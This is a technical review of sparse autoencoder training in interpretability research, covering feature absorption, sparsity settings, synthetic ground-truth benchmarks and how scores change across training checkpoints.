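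In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show that reconstruction error can be close to zero even when no latent matches any true feature. In their demonstration with four known features, the learned encoder directions don't match the features, and the decoder directions are rotated to compensate. They prove that many solutions satisfy the conditions for zero error whenever there are more latents than features. This analysis also omits the L1 penalty, which would raise the loss of many of the rotated solutions. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so only its limit of k active latents can exclude those solutions.

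### Absorption lowers the loss

The argument for sparsity is weaker when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves that the combined loss favours feature absorption in this case.

Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and B occurs only when A does. A occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with B on another 10%. The remaining inputs contain neither. A faithful dictionary has one latent for A and one for B, while an absorbing dictionary has one for A and one that points along A + B. Both reconstruct every input perfectly.

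| | Faithful dictionary (A, B) | Absorbing dictionary (A, A + B) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm when A occurs alone (20% of inputs) | 1 | 1 |
| L1 norm when A occurs with B (10% of inputs) | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.414 |
| Average L1 norm | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.40 | 0.2 + 0.141 ≈ 0.341 |
| Average number of active latents (L0) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Share of A's occurrences on which the A latent fires | 100% | 67% |

The absorbing dictionary has a 15% lower penalty, but its latent for A fails to fire on a third of A's occurrences. By the straight-line rule, 0.341 is also the lowest average penalty that any dictionary can reach while reconstructing these inputs perfectly.

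In practice the L1 penalty also shrinks activations, so reconstruction isn't perfect. As in the calculation for a single latent earlier, each active latent fires λ/2 below its full strength. An input of length a that lies exactly along one latent then adds λa − λ²/4 to the loss, and the averages become:

Faithful: 0.4λ − 0.1λ²

Absorbing: 0.341λ − 0.075λ²

The faithful dictionary's loss exceeds the absorbing dictionary's by about 0.059λ − 0.025λ², which is positive for any λ below about 2.34. The latents for single features stop firing at λ = 2, so the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss at every λ for which those latents fire. At λ = 1, its loss is 0.266, compared with 0.300 for the faithful dictionary.

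Chanin and colleagues also describe the steps between the two dictionaries. Their parameter δ runs from 0 (faithful) to 1 (fully absorbing). The encoder direction of the first latent is A − δB, and the decoder direction of the second is B + δA. Reconstruction is perfect throughout. If A occurs alone with probability p₁₀ and with B with probability p₁₁, the average L1 norm is:

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

With the frequencies above, this falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The formula overstates the saving because it lets the second decoder direction grow longer than 1 at no cost. Weighting each activation by the length of its decoder direction, as the combined loss does, gives:

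p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀

This falls from 0.40 to 0.362 at δ = 0.5 and 0.341 at δ = 1. Under either formula the penalty falls at every step, so the loss does not keep an SAE at the faithful dictionary once it gets there. The result also holds however often A occurs alone, as long as p₁₁ is positive.

To check that training does this, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one feature fired only alongside another, the general latent stopped firing on the shared inputs and the specific latent's decoder direction became a mixture of the two features' directions. Absorption was less complete when they let the general feature vary in strength. With both features at 1.0, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general one fired at 0.22, which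 added a small correction. The general latent turned off when the general feature dropped to 0.75.

The same pattern appears in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One of its latents fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent's decoder direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, switching the "short" latent off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

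Replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on L0 doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. In the example, absorption cuts L0 from 0.40 to 0.30, a proportionally larger reduction than in the L1 norm. A BatchTopK SAE can lower its reconstruction error by using the freed activations for other features. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs as well.

How much absorption matters depends on what the SAE is for. Someone reading the latents on the word "short" loses little, because a latent for "short" already implies the first letter. But using the A latent to detect every instance of A would miss a third of them, and the texts on which the latent fires would not reveal this. If A were deception and B a particular kind of deception, the missed instances could be the important ones.

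### What an SAE does with spare latents

Absorption in the example requires B never to occur without A. If B sometimes occurs alone, latents for A and A + B can't reconstruct it, because that would take a negative activation. With only two latents, the loss then favors a separate latent for B. With three, the SAE can have one latent each for A, B and A + B, so B occurring alone no longer prevents a combined latent. Even two unrelated features occasionally occur together, and a latent for their combination lowers the loss a little.

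A spare latent could instead represent a feature that the SAE has missed. For a feature of length 1 that occurs alone with frequency p, this lowers the loss by p(1 − λ/2)². A latent for a combination of two known features with frequency r lowers it by only r(0.586λ − λ²/4). At λ = 0.1 these reductions are 0.90p and 0.056r, so the combination would have to be about 16 times as common as the missing feature to lower the loss as much. Adding a missing feature therefore lowers the loss much more while common ones are still missing, but a combination can lower it by a similar amount once only very rare ones remain. A larger λ also reduces how much more common the combination has to be.

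With an unlimited number of latents, this ends in the infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input that *SAEBench* gives as a limiting case. This SAE meets the straight-line limit on every input, so its L1 norm is as low as a perfect reconstruction allows. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) had already described it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* as "completely structure-less and uninteresting", and used it to argue against treating the balance of sparsity and reconstruction as the goal. They add that a TopK SAE initialised by their method would reach the optimal reconstruction error in this limit before its first training step, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss would be an untrained one.

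No real SAE comes near this limit, because covering all the directions of a space with hundreds of dimensions takes an astronomical number of latents. The example is therefore a counterexample to a general claim rather than a prediction about real SAEs. It also concerns width, which stays fixed during a run, so it is a better reason for caution when comparing SAEs of different sizes than when comparing checkpoints. Gao and colleagues argue similarly that it isn't fair to compare the reconstruction errors of finite SAEs with different widths, because more latents make a low error easier to reach.

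### No natural value of λ

All these results take λ as given. We might hope to find the right value from the data. If every activation were a sum of about 20 features, the reconstruction error should fall steeply as the SAE uses more latents, up to about 20, and then level off. The right λ would produce the sparsity at this bend, or knee, in the curve.

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs with different values of λ and plotted L0 against the share of variance left unexplained. They consistently found a smooth trade-off with no knee. They take this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose activations into sparse parts, but say that confirming it would take many more experiments.

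The caution is warranted, because a knee could be hidden even if a correct decomposition exists. Some tokens may involve five features and others fifty, and weak features contribute much less variance than strong ones, so averaging over all of them would smooth out the knee. Whether or not a correct decomposition exists, someone choosing a checkpoint by loss has to set λ on other grounds. A poor choice of λ changes what the lowest loss means, since an L0 that is too low can lead an SAE to mix several features in one latent.

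### When more data leads to the same features

If the loss picked out one definite set of features, separate training runs with enough data should all find it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a theorem that states when this happens. They compare an SAE trained on N activations with another trained on a random fraction q of them. To measure how far apart the two are, they reorder the latents of one SAE to match the other as closely as possible and take the remaining distance between the directions:

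d = min over reorderings P of ‖D₁ − D₂P‖

D₁ and D₂ hold the decoder directions of the two SAEs, scaled to length 1, and the encoder has its own distance of the same form. Under four assumptions, both distances shrink to zero as N grows, for any fixed fraction q:

1. **Same objective.** Both runs use the same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity mechanism and loss weights.
2. **Representative samples.** The average loss on each sample approaches the average over all possible activations, uniformly for all settings of the weights.
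3. **Successful optimisation.** Training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest loss on its sample as the data grow.
4. **Identifiability.** Every SAE with the lowest possible loss has the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order, and any SAE with clearly different directions has a clearly higher loss.

The proof uses the second and third assumptions to show that both SAEs have close to the lowest possible loss. The fourth assumption implies that an SAE whose directions differ from the best ones by at least ε has a loss at least a fixed amount Δ(ε) above the minimum. Once both losses are less than Δ(ε) above the minimum, both sets of directions must be within ε of the best set, and therefore close to each other.

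The first assumption is under the researcher's control, and random sampling makes the second reasonable. The third is an idealisation, since SAE training can get stuck, but better training methods can bring it closer to true. Identifiability is different because it is a property of the loss and the data. If two dictionaries both reach the lowest loss, no amount of data or training will distinguish between them.

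The lowest loss may not determine a single dictionary. Cui and colleagues' uniqueness result requires extremely rare, independent features, and real features are often related. Tang and colleagues' rotated solutions show that reconstruction loss alone cannot distinguish between many dictionaries. Uniqueness also fails if the SAE with the lowest loss has a latent that never fires, because that latent's direction can be anything without changing the loss.

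Repeated training runs also support this explanation. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. That alone could mean that training got stuck in different places, which would violate the third assumption instead. But they also cite later work by Gerasimov and others, who found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur from run to run. This looks more like the rotation problem, where the loss fixes the subspace but barely depends on which directions span it. In the theorem, Δ(ε) would be zero or tiny for those features. The data-budget experiments of Ghosh and colleagues fit this explanation too, since reconstruction came close to that of a fully trained SAE well before individual features matched.

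Even with all four assumptions, the theorem guarantees only that the two SAEs match each other. In the absorption example with two latents, A and A + B are the only pair of decoder directions with the lowest loss, so more data would make separate runs converge on the same absorbing dictionary. Features that recur across runs are therefore not necessarily the ones the network represents.

### The lowest loss and the way down

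For choosing a checkpoint, whether an SAE gets more interpretable as its loss falls during a run matters more than whether the SAE with the lowest possible loss is interpretable, because real runs stop well short of that loss. Interpretability could improve steadily for most of the way to the minimum even if the SAE at the minimum isn't interpretable.

Tang and colleagues give an example in which a lower loss does mean better features. An SAE has two latents for two features, but the first latent fires on both and the second is dead. The first latent's decoder direction lies halfway between the features, so the SAE reconstructs both badly. Small changes to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone don't reduce the loss, so training can stall there. An SAE with one latent per feature has a lower loss and two monosemantic latents instead of a polysemantic one. Tang and colleagues use this to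 explain why reviving dead latents works. They also show that training can stall in the same way at a solution with absorption, so an SAE that has absorbed a feature may well stay that way.

Both effects can occur in a single run. The table below follows the earlier example at λ = 0.1, assuming the SAE first learns A, then learns B, then absorbs A into the second latent.

| Stage | Directions learned | Combined loss | Share of A's occurrences on which the A latent fires |
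|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.400 | – |
| 2 | A | 0.129 | 100% |
| 3 | A and B | 0.039 | 100% |
| 4 | A and A + B | 0.033 | 67% |

More than 98% of the fall in loss comes from learning the two features. The last step lowers the loss very little but makes the A latent less reliable. Selecting the checkpoint with the lowest loss would keep the stage 4 SAE, even though the stage 3 SAE would do better on a sparse probe for A. An automated interpretability score might not distinguish the two, because it rarely detects missing instances.

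The order of the stages is an assumption, however. The best single direction for these inputs tilts about 22 degrees from A towards B, because the two occur together so often. A real SAE might learn that mixture first and then go straight to the absorbing dictionary, in which case no checkpoint would contain the faithful dictionary.

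## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

Researchers need to know the true features to tell a faithful dictionary from an absorbing one, but nobody knows the true features of a language model. Researchers therefore also train SAEs on synthetic activations. They choose a set of directions to serve as the features, decide at random which features each example contains and how strongly, and add up the directions. The SAE receives only the sums. After training, the researchers compare its latents with the original features.

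Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, define two scores for this comparison, which Chanin calls GT-MCC and GT-F1. GT-MCC (ground-truth mean correlation coefficient) compares directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, in the way that makes the total similarity as high as possible, and averages the similarity of the pairs:

GT-MCC = (1/m) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

Here wⱼ is a latent's decoder direction, dᵢ is the direction of its paired feature, and m is the number of pairs. Both directions have length 1. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and a random one still scores above 0 because, among thousands of features, some will point roughly the same way as any given latent.

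GT-F1 measures how well each latent's firing detects its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and GT-F1 is the average F1 over latents. *SynthSAEBench* finds the best-matching feature by decoder direction, while Chanin's later audit describes it as the best-correlated feature. The two matching methods could give very different results for an SAE with a shuffled decoder.

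In the earlier example with features A and B, the faithful dictionary scores 1 on both GT-MCC and GT-F1. The absorbing dictionary's directions have similarities of 1 and 0.71 to their features, so its GT-MCC is 0.85. Its first latent has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67, for an F1 of 0.8. Its second latent fires exactly when B is present, for an F1 of 1, so the dictionary's GT-F1 is 0.9.

### An L0 that is too low

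In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use synthetic data to test what happens when an SAE has to be sparser than the data. Their smallest model has five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the last four features each included a component of the first. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reversed the sign of the correlation, that component became negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could similarly contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature, because the two rarely occur together.

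The L0 = 1.8 SAE started at the correct dictionary, so the mixing can't be a result of training getting stuck before reaching it. Minimizing the loss moved the SAE away from the correct dictionary. If someone had saved the first and last checkpoints of this run, choosing the one with the lower loss would have kept the worse one. Real runs don't start at the correct dictionary, so this experiment shows that minimizing the loss can make the dictionary worse, but not how often it does so in practice.

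A calculation with two perpendicular features of length 1 shows how mixing features in a latent can reduce reconstruction error. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with the second on another 40%, and only one latent may fire on each input. With the correct dictionary, the SAE reconstructs the first feature but loses the second whenever both occur, so the average squared error is 0.4. Tilting the first latent about 34 degrees towards the second feature lowers the average error to 0.154. The SAE then reconstructs the first feature less well when it occurs alone, but recovers most of the input when both occur. If the second latent can change too, the error can reach zero with the absorbing dictionary, which has one latent for the first feature and one for the sum of the two, so no input needs more than one latent.

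Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for any number of features. Suppose some inputs contain more features than the SAE has latents available to represent them. If a latent tilts by a small amount ε towards a feature that the SAE sometimes leaves out, the error on those inputs falls in proportion to ε, while the error on other inputs rises only in proportion to ε², which is much smaller. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

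The theorem predicts mixing whenever features occur together, even by chance, but in the five-feature experiment mixing disappeared when the correlation was zero. This is probably because the theorem's SAE has no bias terms. A trained SAE can use its decoder bias to add the average amount of a missing feature to every reconstruction, so a latent improves the reconstruction only by adding what its firing predicts beyond that average. This would also explain the negative components.

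### A plot on which the correct dictionary looks worse

The larger model in *Sparse but Wrong* has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between features and a true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with L0s of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures of features. At 5, every latent was affected, and the latents for common features were affected most.

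They then built an SAE from the correct dictionary, let only five latents fire per input on average, and compared its reconstruction error with that of the trained SAE.

| SAE with L0 = 5 | Mean squared error | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2.73 | Mixtures of correlated features |
| Built from the true features | 4.88 | One feature each |

The trained SAE's error is 44% lower than the correct dictionary's. The paper's central plot extends this comparison to other values of L0. One curve shows the error of an SAE trained at each L0, and the other shows the error of the correct dictionary, whose directions stay fixed while the number of latents that may fire changes. Below the true L0 of 11, the trained SAEs have lower error. Researchers often compare SAE designs with plots like this and prefer the design with the lower curve. Here, that would mean rejecting the correct dictionary in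 favour of latents that, at the lowest L0 values, barely resemble the true features.

The damage occurs only when L0 is too low for any SAE to describe the inputs properly. With five active latents for eleven active features, even the correct dictionary must leave out more than half of the features. At an L0 of 11, training found the true features, so low error and correct latents did not conflict. The result is therefore a strong argument against using reconstruction error to choose between designs at an arbitrary L0, but a weaker one against choosing the minimum-loss checkpoint within a run. However, if the L0 of a TopK or BatchTopK run is too low, this cannot be detected from the loss of its checkpoints.

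Starting training with too low an L0 can also leave an SAE with incorrect features, even if L0 is later corrected. In one experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually moved L0 to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then trained for another 5,000 steps. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 ended up with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many incorrect ones. They think the mixed latents form a local minimum that is hard to leave. Choosing an earlier checkpoint from such a run wouldn't help, because L0 was too low earlier in training. Anthropic's usual schedule raises λ from zero, so L0 approaches its final value from above, which seems safer.

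### Finding a suitable L0

Reconstruction error can't identify the right L0, since allowing more latents to fire generally lowers it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the decoder directions instead. Their measure, c_dec, is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

Latents resemble each other more if many of them contain a component of the same common feature. For example, two otherwise perpendicular latents that each have a component of 0.3 along a third feature have a similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The method, which needs no labels, is to train SAEs with a range of L0 values and look for the lowest c_dec.

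In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features in 40 dimensions, which made them overlap. An SAE with 25 latents did best at an L0 of 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Its latents still mixed in some of the rarer features, because the SAE had no latents for them. For JumpReLU SAEs, c_dec was also lowest at 11, and a wide range of sparsity coefficients λ gave an L0 close to 11. So although theory gives no natural value for λ, the exact choice hardly matters for JumpReLU in this model.

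Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two real language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and compared c_dec with sparse probing on more than 100 tasks. The curve of c_dec against L0 has a clear minimum for Llama. For layer 5 of Gemma, the curve rises steeply at low L0 but is nearly flat over a long range above that, with its lowest point somewhere in the flat part. In both models, probing worked best at the bend just before the steep rise, at an L0 of around 200. At layer 12 of Gemma, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Most of the public SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100.

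The language-model evidence is weaker than the synthetic evidence because sparse probing is only an indirect measure. Where the curve had no clear minimum, the best L0 also had to be estimated from a bend in it. There may not be a single right L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma appeared less mixed than at 200 and others more mixed, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take as a sign that L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. They recommend using c_dec alongside other tests, mainly to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low.

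c_dec is a poor score for choosing checkpoints. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so an untrained SAE could score very well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that c_dec is noisy from step to step and takes many steps to respond when L0 changes.

### Sixteen thousand features

The models in *Sparse but Wrong* are tiny and mostly lack overlapping features and hierarchies. The standard model in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It generates each activation in four steps:

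1. Choose which features are present. Their frequencies range from 40% down to 0.05%, and weak random correlations link them.
2. Apply the hierarchy. Most of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can occur only if its parent does. Of the features that share a parent, at most one can occur at a time.
3. Draw a strength for each feature that is present, and scale it by the strength of its parent.
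4. Add up the directions, weighted by strength, plus a constant vector.

About 34 features are present on average. A feature and its closest neighbour have a cosine similarity of about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce the same similarity in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. They give each SAE only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because this is probably also true of SAEs for language models.

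The experiments compared five sparse autoencoder designs (L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each. Matching Pursuit has no separate encoder. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains.

Better reconstruction did not mean better feature recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on GT-MCC and GT-F1, the two measures of recovery. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but had the best scores on both. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were close to each other on all three measures. The highest GT-F1 of any SAE was about 0.88, well short of the 0.974 that ordinary classifiers reached when trained with labels on the same activations.

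To find out why Matching Pursuit does so well on reconstruction, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As overlap increased, the other designs reconstructed less of the variance, as expected, but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed more of it, even as their GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell. The sequential search apparently finds combinations of latents that fit the overlaps but don't correspond to the features present.

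This comparison of five designs is good evidence that reconstruction error is a poor basis for choosing between designs. It is weaker evidence about checkpoints, because the five designs minimise different losses. For example, a Matryoshka SAE's final reconstruction is poor partly because of its nested groups, which the other designs don't have. All the checkpoints of one run share a design, and the comparison doesn't show whether those with lower loss have better features.

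The two ground-truth scores can also rank SAEs differently. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the same data, one for each combination of the five designs and seven L0 values. GT-F1 fell steadily as L0 rose for every design except Matryoshka, which peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. GT-MCC rose gently or levelled off. A higher L0 makes latents fire more often when their feature is absent, which lowers precision and therefore GT-F1, but GT-MCC doesn't measure firing. The rise in GT-MCC is consistent with the finding in *Sparse but Wrong* that a low L0 damages the latents' directions. Choosing the best SAE therefore requires deciding whether accurate directions or accurate firing matters more, even when the true features are known.

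### Recovery can fail even at the right L0

Setting L0 correctly does not guarantee that an SAE recovers the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, matching both the number of latents and the target L0 of 20 to the data. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two kinds of data tested. These conditions are harsh, since by an approximation in *SynthSAEBench* the features overlap about two and a half times as much as in that benchmark's standard model. But explained variance of around 70% is in the range reported for SAEs trained on real models, so a figure like that does not by itself show that an SAE has recovered the true features.

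In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tried to map when SAEs recover features that imply one another and when they merge them. In 200 training runs, the SAEs did neither. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median similarity between a feature and its closest latent was only 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 Plascencia required for recovery. The SAEs activated about ten times as many latents as there were features present.

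This complicates the theory of absorption, which concerns the SAE with the lowest possible combined loss. Plascencia's SAEs apparently never reached that minimum. If they stopped short of a sparser solution with a lower combined loss, the problem was the training rather than the loss function, and a lower loss might have come with better latents. However, the 200 runs covered only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so other settings may behave differently.

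Cui and colleagues also checked their theory on synthetic data and found that SAEs generally failed to recover all the features unless the features were extremely sparse.

### The missing measurement

The most direct synthetic test of checkpoint selection would plot GT-MCC and GT-F1 alongside the loss over training. If the scores peaked before the loss reached its minimum, an earlier checkpoint would be better. Neither *Sparse but Wrong* nor *SynthSAEBench* includes such a plot. Chanin's audit tracks SAEs through training only on Gemma, where the true features are unknown. It scores its synthetic SAEs only after training ends.

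The test would take little effort, since training one SAE on the standard *SynthSAEBench* model takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU and the software already computes both scores. BatchTopK SAEs would be the easiest to test because, for L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, the benchmark keeps adjusting the sparsity coefficient during training to reach a target L0, so the logged losses from different checkpoints would not be comparable.

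*Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) examined the loss near the correct dictionary rather than during training. It generated data from a known dictionary, moved an autoencoder's weights away from that dictionary in a random direction, and plotted the squared error. In four of its plots, the error fell steadily as the weights got closer to the correct dictionary, which suggested that the dictionary is a local minimum. This autoencoder had no limit on L0 that forced it to leave features out, which may explain why the result seems to contradict *Sparse but Wrong*. Moving the weights in a random direction is also unlikely to reveal a decrease in loss that occurs mainly when latents tilt towards particular features.

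### From known features to language models

All these synthetic models assume that features are fixed directions that add together. If language models represent some concepts in another way, the experiments don't cover those concepts. Even if the assumption holds, nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how strongly they are related, and these properties can change which SAE performs best. For instance, when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary much more, plain L1 SAEs had the highest GT-MCC of all five designs.

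*SynthSAEBench* describes its benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE design that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. A design that succeeds on the benchmark may still fail on a real model. The paper also reports that the benchmark reproduces several patterns from language models, including the strong probing results of Matryoshka SAEs despite their poor reconstruction. This makes the synthetic data more believable, but the agreement is about the ranking of designs, and a ranking of checkpoints could depend on details that the data lacks.

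Experiments on synthetic data also can't test whether automated interpretability picks the right checkpoint, because the features are random directions with no meaning or text attached to them. GT-MCC and GT-F1 measure whether an SAE has found the true features, but a true feature of a language model might still be hard for a person to understand.

Board games offered an earlier compromise between synthetic data and language. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, evaluated SAEs on chess and Othello, using the board state as ground truth. The position of every piece is known exactly, so a researcher can check whether a latent fires when, say, a knight is on a particular square. The activations come from a trained network, which makes them more realistic than sums of random directions.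 But researchers don't know which properties of the board the network represents, or along which directions, so they can't compute GT-MCC.

One measure from synthetic data does transfer to language models. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, apply the GT-MCC calculation to two SAEs from separate training runs instead of comparing one SAE with the true features. On synthetic data, they found that agreement between runs reliably indicated recovery of the true features. TopK SAEs trained on a language model reached an agreement of 0.80. However, as with the theorem on data and convergence, two runs can agree on the same absorbing dictionary. Choosing a checkpoint this way would also require training at least two SAEs and comparing them at matching steps.

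## Measurements along training runs

Three groups have measured how interpretability scores change as SAEs are trained longer on real language models. Karvonen et al. and Chanin scored checkpoints of the same SAE, while Ghosh et al. trained separate SAEs on different amounts of data. None was trying to choose a checkpoint, but their results are the most direct evidence on whether an SAE's features become more interpretable as its loss falls.

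### The first tenth of a run

Karvonen and colleagues scored TopK and ReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents after 0, 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens (the full run). For many of the scores, most of the improvement came in the first 50 million tokens, and the rest came slowly. They caution that a small improvement in a score may reflect a large improvement in quality, so longer training may still be worthwhile, especially for SAEs with more latents.

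That is a good reason to avoid very early checkpoints, but it hardly helps with choosing between late ones. At 0 tokens the SAE has random weights, so most of the gain may come from training the SAE at all. Only two of the six checkpoints come after 50 million tokens. If a score peaked at 300 million tokens and then fell slightly, these measurements would miss the peak.

### Scores that rise throughout training

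Chanin took snapshots much more often. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, with k set to 50 or 100, and saved 28 snapshots per SAE. All four have 32,768 latents and take their input from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The snapshots are 50 million tokens apart between 100 million and 1 billion tokens, and 100 million apart after that. The learning rate stays constant for the first 1.2 billion tokens and falls steadily over the last 300 million.

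A second set consists of twelve Matryoshka SAEs, each trained on 300 million tokens with a snapshot every 30 million. There are four variants, in which the training program randomly draws one, two, three or four nested group sizes at each step. Chanin trained each variant with three random seeds to distinguish real differences between variants from chance.

In the four long runs, reconstruction, automated interpretability, both kinds of sparse probing and the RAVEL disentanglement score all improved throughout training. Chanin describes these rises as monotonic for every SAE, probably meaning the overall trend, since the scores also fluctuate between snapshots. The two components of the RAVEL score, cause and isolation, stayed nearly flat. Their average is much less noisy than either component, perhaps because when edits change the intended attribute more often, they also disturb other attributes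 more often. A small improvement could therefore be visible only in the average.

Reconstruction kept improving, so the lowest-loss checkpoint of a BatchTopK run would be the last snapshot or one very close to it. Choosing by automated interpretability, probing or RAVEL scores would also give a checkpoint near the end of the run. The evidence is slightly less direct for the Matryoshka SAEs, because the squared error of the whole SAE is only one part of their training loss, which sums the errors of all the nested groups.

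This evidence comes from one layer of one language model, and each long run used a single random seed. The twelve shorter runs show broadly the same trends, but with more noise, and Chanin notes that they may not have converged.

### Scores that fall

SCR and TPP did not follow the same pattern. Chanin fitted a straight line to each SAE's scores after the first 100 million tokens. On SCR with 10 latents removed, which he treats as the standard setting, the slopes for the BatchTopK SAEs were −0.065 per billion tokens at k = 50 and −0.033 at k = 100. Over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens, the fitted scores fell by about 0.09 at k = 50 and 0.05 at k = 100. These are large drops, given that two public SAEs for the same layer score only 0.17 and 0.29. The result is similar with 20 latents removed. The Matryoshka SAEs did not decline on SCR at the standard setting, but they did when 50 or more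 latents were removed.

For TPP, the direction depends on how many latents the test removes. The table gives the slopes per billion tokens.

| SAE | 10 removed | 20 removed | 50 removed | 100 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, k = 50 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.046 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, k = 100 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.056 | −0.062 |
| Matryoshka, k = 50 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.028 | −0.026 |
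| Matryoshka, k = 100 | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.029 | −0.046 |

Someone choosing a checkpoint by TPP would tend to pick a late one when the test removes 10 latents and an early one when it removes 50, even for the same SAE.

In one of Chanin's control experiments, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on SCR, so the score presumably rises at the start of training before it declines. The slopes come from straight lines fitted to later snapshots, so they don't show exactly how early the best checkpoint would be.

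This is the clearest case on a language model where choosing by a score would give a different checkpoint than choosing by the loss. Chanin blames the tests rather than the SAEs, and if he is right, the earlier checkpoint would not be better.

### Jitter between snapshots

A score can rise over a whole run and still be too noisy to rank neighbouring checkpoints. Chanin measures noise in the four long runs with a signal-to-noise ratio:

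SNR = spread of the four SAEs' average scores / typical scatter of one SAE's scores around its own trend

The ratio is the standard deviation of the SAEs' average scores divided by the standard deviation of each SAE's scores around a smooth curve fitted to them. Both standard deviations exclude the first 100 million tokens. In an invented example where the first is 0.018 and the second is 0.010, the ratio is 1.8.

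Automated interpretability has that ratio. The ratio is 14.2 for squared error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing at k = 1, and 2.6 for RAVEL disentanglement. Chanin concludes that when a measure's ratio is below about 2, picking the better of these SAEs from one snapshot of each is close to a coin flip.

These ratios measure differences between SAEs relative to checkpoint jitter. They don't compare one checkpoint of a run with another, because fitting the curve removes the improvement over training. If four SAEs all improved from 0.70 to 0.85 along nearly the same curve, the ratio would be close to zero, but the score would still easily distinguish an early checkpoint from a late one. The high ratio for squared error also partly reflects the choice of SAEs, since an SAE with 100 active latents reconstructs better than one with 50. Chanin doesn't report a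 ratio for checkpoint selection, which would divide the change in score between two checkpoints by the jitter.

The jitter still matters when choosing a checkpoint by score. If a score has stopped improving and only fluctuates at random, the highest of the 24 snapshots from 100 million tokens onwards will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. It will be the final snapshot only one time in 24. A higher score at an earlier checkpoint is therefore very weak evidence that it is better than the final one.

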